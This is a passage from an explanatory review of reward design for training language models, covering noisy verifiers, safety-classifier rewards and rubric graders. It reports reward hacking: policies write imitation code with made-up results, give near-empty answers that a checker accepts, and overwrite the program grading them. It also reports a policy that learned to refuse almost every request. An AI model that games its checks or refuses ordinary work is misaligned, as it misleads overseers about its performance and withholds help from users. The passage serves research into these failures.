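The damage was smaller than these figures might suggest. According to Gupta and Joshi, having a small language model re-examine the rejected answers improved accuracy by only 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points. A short calculation shows why. Let a be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

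J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the policy's learning depends on this difference. As long as J is above zero, errors shrink the signal but don't reverse it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, whereas language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for one checker of each kind on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so its J was 0.90. The language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50.

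A policy can sometimes learn at a much lower J. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

The Qwen result is somewhat suspect. A maths version of the same model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

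### What if the policy can find the errors?

The calculation with J assumes that errors are random, so the policy can't learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that depend on what the policy writes. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly, and deliberately built faults into the checker.

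Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed learning, because the policy stopped using that format. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. One faulty checker accepted answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Progress stalled because almost all responses earned the same reward.

Two other faulty checkers each accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was a polite opener, the policy learned to use it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but ended at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the word was associated with programming, the policy learned to write imitation code followed by made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

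These outcomes depended on how often the policy already used the word and how much more reward it earned with the word than without it. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict them. Continuation C in the earlier example was dangerous because of the same two factors.

Checkers in ordinary use can also fail in this way. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a checker that combined rules with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which re-examined answers the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf language model, the policy averaged 57.3% accuracy on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. They then fine-tuned the checking model on correct judgements, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers.

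The policy exploited the improved checker. After about 450 training steps its reward jumped, but its accuracy as judged by GPT-4o later fell sharply. Most of the new responses were nearly empty or meaningless, and the checker accepted them as correct. Before its accuracy collapsed, the policy scored at most 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone. On a second set of training problems it scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with rules alone.

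In another run, Huang and colleagues used a checking model that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that written reasoning can let irrelevant text influence the verdict. This is encouraging for classifiers, which also judge without written reasoning, but it is a single run, and Hong and colleagues' policies collapsed when their maths classifier was frozen.

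Programmed checks can also accept wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a maths checker that accepts any answer off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grows with the size of the number. This wouldn't matter on AIME, where no answer is above 999.

Such errors do more harm if the policy can produce them at will. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests for short programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The share of programs that passed by mistake did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy evidently hadn't learned to cause these errors. In another study, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up exploiting this in 99.9% of its responses and solving only 1.2% of the problems. A programmed check is therefore hard to exploit only if the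 policy can't alter it and it tests what the developers want.

### A safety classifier as the reward

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment much like the older toxicity experiments. It used a 4-billion-parameter safety classifier as the reward for a language model of the same size, Qwen3-4B. The classifier belongs to the Qwen3Guard family, developed by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. These classifiers label a reply safe, unsafe or controversial, and also detect whether it is a refusal.

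In the simpler of two experiments, the reward was 1 if the classifier called both the reasoning and the reply safe, and 0 otherwise. The other experiment added WorldPM, a preference model that scores helpfulness. If W is WorldPM's score, the combined reward was:

- the lower of −10 and W for unsafe text,
- the lower of −5 and W for a refusal,
- W for anything else.

The team avoided grading the results with Qwen3Guard itself. It used another safety classifier, WildGuard, and a much larger Qwen model. These are the figures without a written reasoning stage:

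| | Before training | Classifier only | Classifier and preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to the larger Qwen model | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refused | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Wins on ArenaHard, a test of general usefulness | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

With the classifier as the only reward, the policy learned to refuse nearly everything. The training prompts were all harmful requests, so every refusal earned the full reward. The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the policy refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

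The classifier correctly rated refusals as safe, since they usually are, but the reward didn't measure usefulness. Neither did toxicity scores or the question Anthropic asked its harmlessness labellers. The damage was mostly limited to requests that looked dangerous. The ArenaHard score fell by only one point, and scores for maths, programming and science hardly changed.

Adding the preference model solved the refusal problem, but how much it reduced safety depends on the grader. The team emphasises WildGuard's safety figure, which stays above 97% with or without written reasoning. However, the larger Qwen model classified 13.5% of the combined policy's replies as unsafe, compared with 0.3% for the policy trained on the classifier alone. A flat refusal is easy to recognise as safe, whereas a partly helpful reply to a harmful request leaves more room for disagreement. No people rated the replies,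 so it isn't clear which grader was more accurate.

The combined reward uses the classifier to decide whether a reply is acceptable and the preference model to rank the acceptable ones. In *DeepSeek-R1*, by contrast, the safety classifier and the helpfulness model score replies to different prompts, so a reply to a safety prompt gets no credit for being useful. DeepSeek relied on its other training data to keep the model helpful.

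The Qwen experiment also shows why it matters whether the goal stays the same. Once all the replies are safe, they all get a reward of 1, and the developers need another way to judge which is most useful. In maths, developers still want correct answers when the policy has become very good, and they can supply harder problems when it solves all the old ones.

### Can a general model apply written criteria?

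Many tasks have no answer key, and a safety label covers too little of what makes a reply good. Developers can instead write down what they want and have a language model check each reply against it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their rules are written statements, for example that refusals should not be judgmental, whereas DeepSeek's are programs.

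Mu and colleagues used written rules to avoid two problems with human comparisons. Labellers without precise instructions can make a model too cautious or preachy, and developers who change their safety policy may have to pay for new labels. With written rules, developers can edit a sentence instead. The method still uses a small amount of human data. The resulting model achieved an F1 score of 97.1 for behaving safely without refusing too much, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

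*Rubrics* take this further by using different criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has a weight, and the reward combines the grader's verdicts on all of them. For the question about bread that never rises, a rubric might give 3 points for naming a likely cause, 2 for suggesting a remedy and 1 for being polite. The rude answer about dead yeast would earn 3 of the 6 points, the polite remark about bread would earn 1, and a polite answer with a likely cause and a remedy would earn all 6. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer is correct.

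*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards depend on a known correct answer, and that rubrics extend training to tasks that lack one. Rubrics can also help when the correct answer is known. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct maths answer, where a check of the final answer alone would give full reward. It also reports a project in which programmed checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either alone.

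Like an older toxicity classifier, a rubric grader doesn't require anyone to compare the policy's outputs, and anyone with the same criteria and the same grader can score new text. Developers write the criteria themselves instead of relying on another organisation's old labels. The criteria can cover several qualities at once, and the grader can read the prompt as well as the reply. However, a rubric grader takes more compute to run than a small classifier, because a much larger model has to judge every response, often on several criteria.

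The grader and the rubric can both be wrong, and a better grader doesn't correct errors in the rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical questions in which a weak grader increasingly gave credit for criteria that the policy had not met. These errors rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria during training. With a strong grader, this trend did not appear. Yet on 78.4% of prompts, other models judging without the rubric preferred the original model's replies to the trained model's. The policy had apparently got better at meeting the rubric without writing better answers. In another study, researchers gave graders eight different biases, and policies learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 steps.

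The table sets out how well the evidence supports each condition for choosing a fixed reward:

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Success can be checked | R1-Zero improved greatly at maths with programmed checks; Qwen's safety classifier alone produced mass refusals | Strong for maths and programming, weak for open-ended tasks |
| Errors are rare | Random errors mostly slow learning, though Xu, Li and colleagues report that frequent false rejections severely impaired it | Weak, because a low error rate doesn't rule out collapse |
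| Errors are hard to reach | Egashira and colleagues built in the errors themselves; Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a more accurate checker | Fairly strong, but mostly from small models and maths |
| The goal doesn't shift | A correct answer stays correct, while a safety score can't rank replies that are all safe | Indirect, because none of these experiments varies this condition alone |
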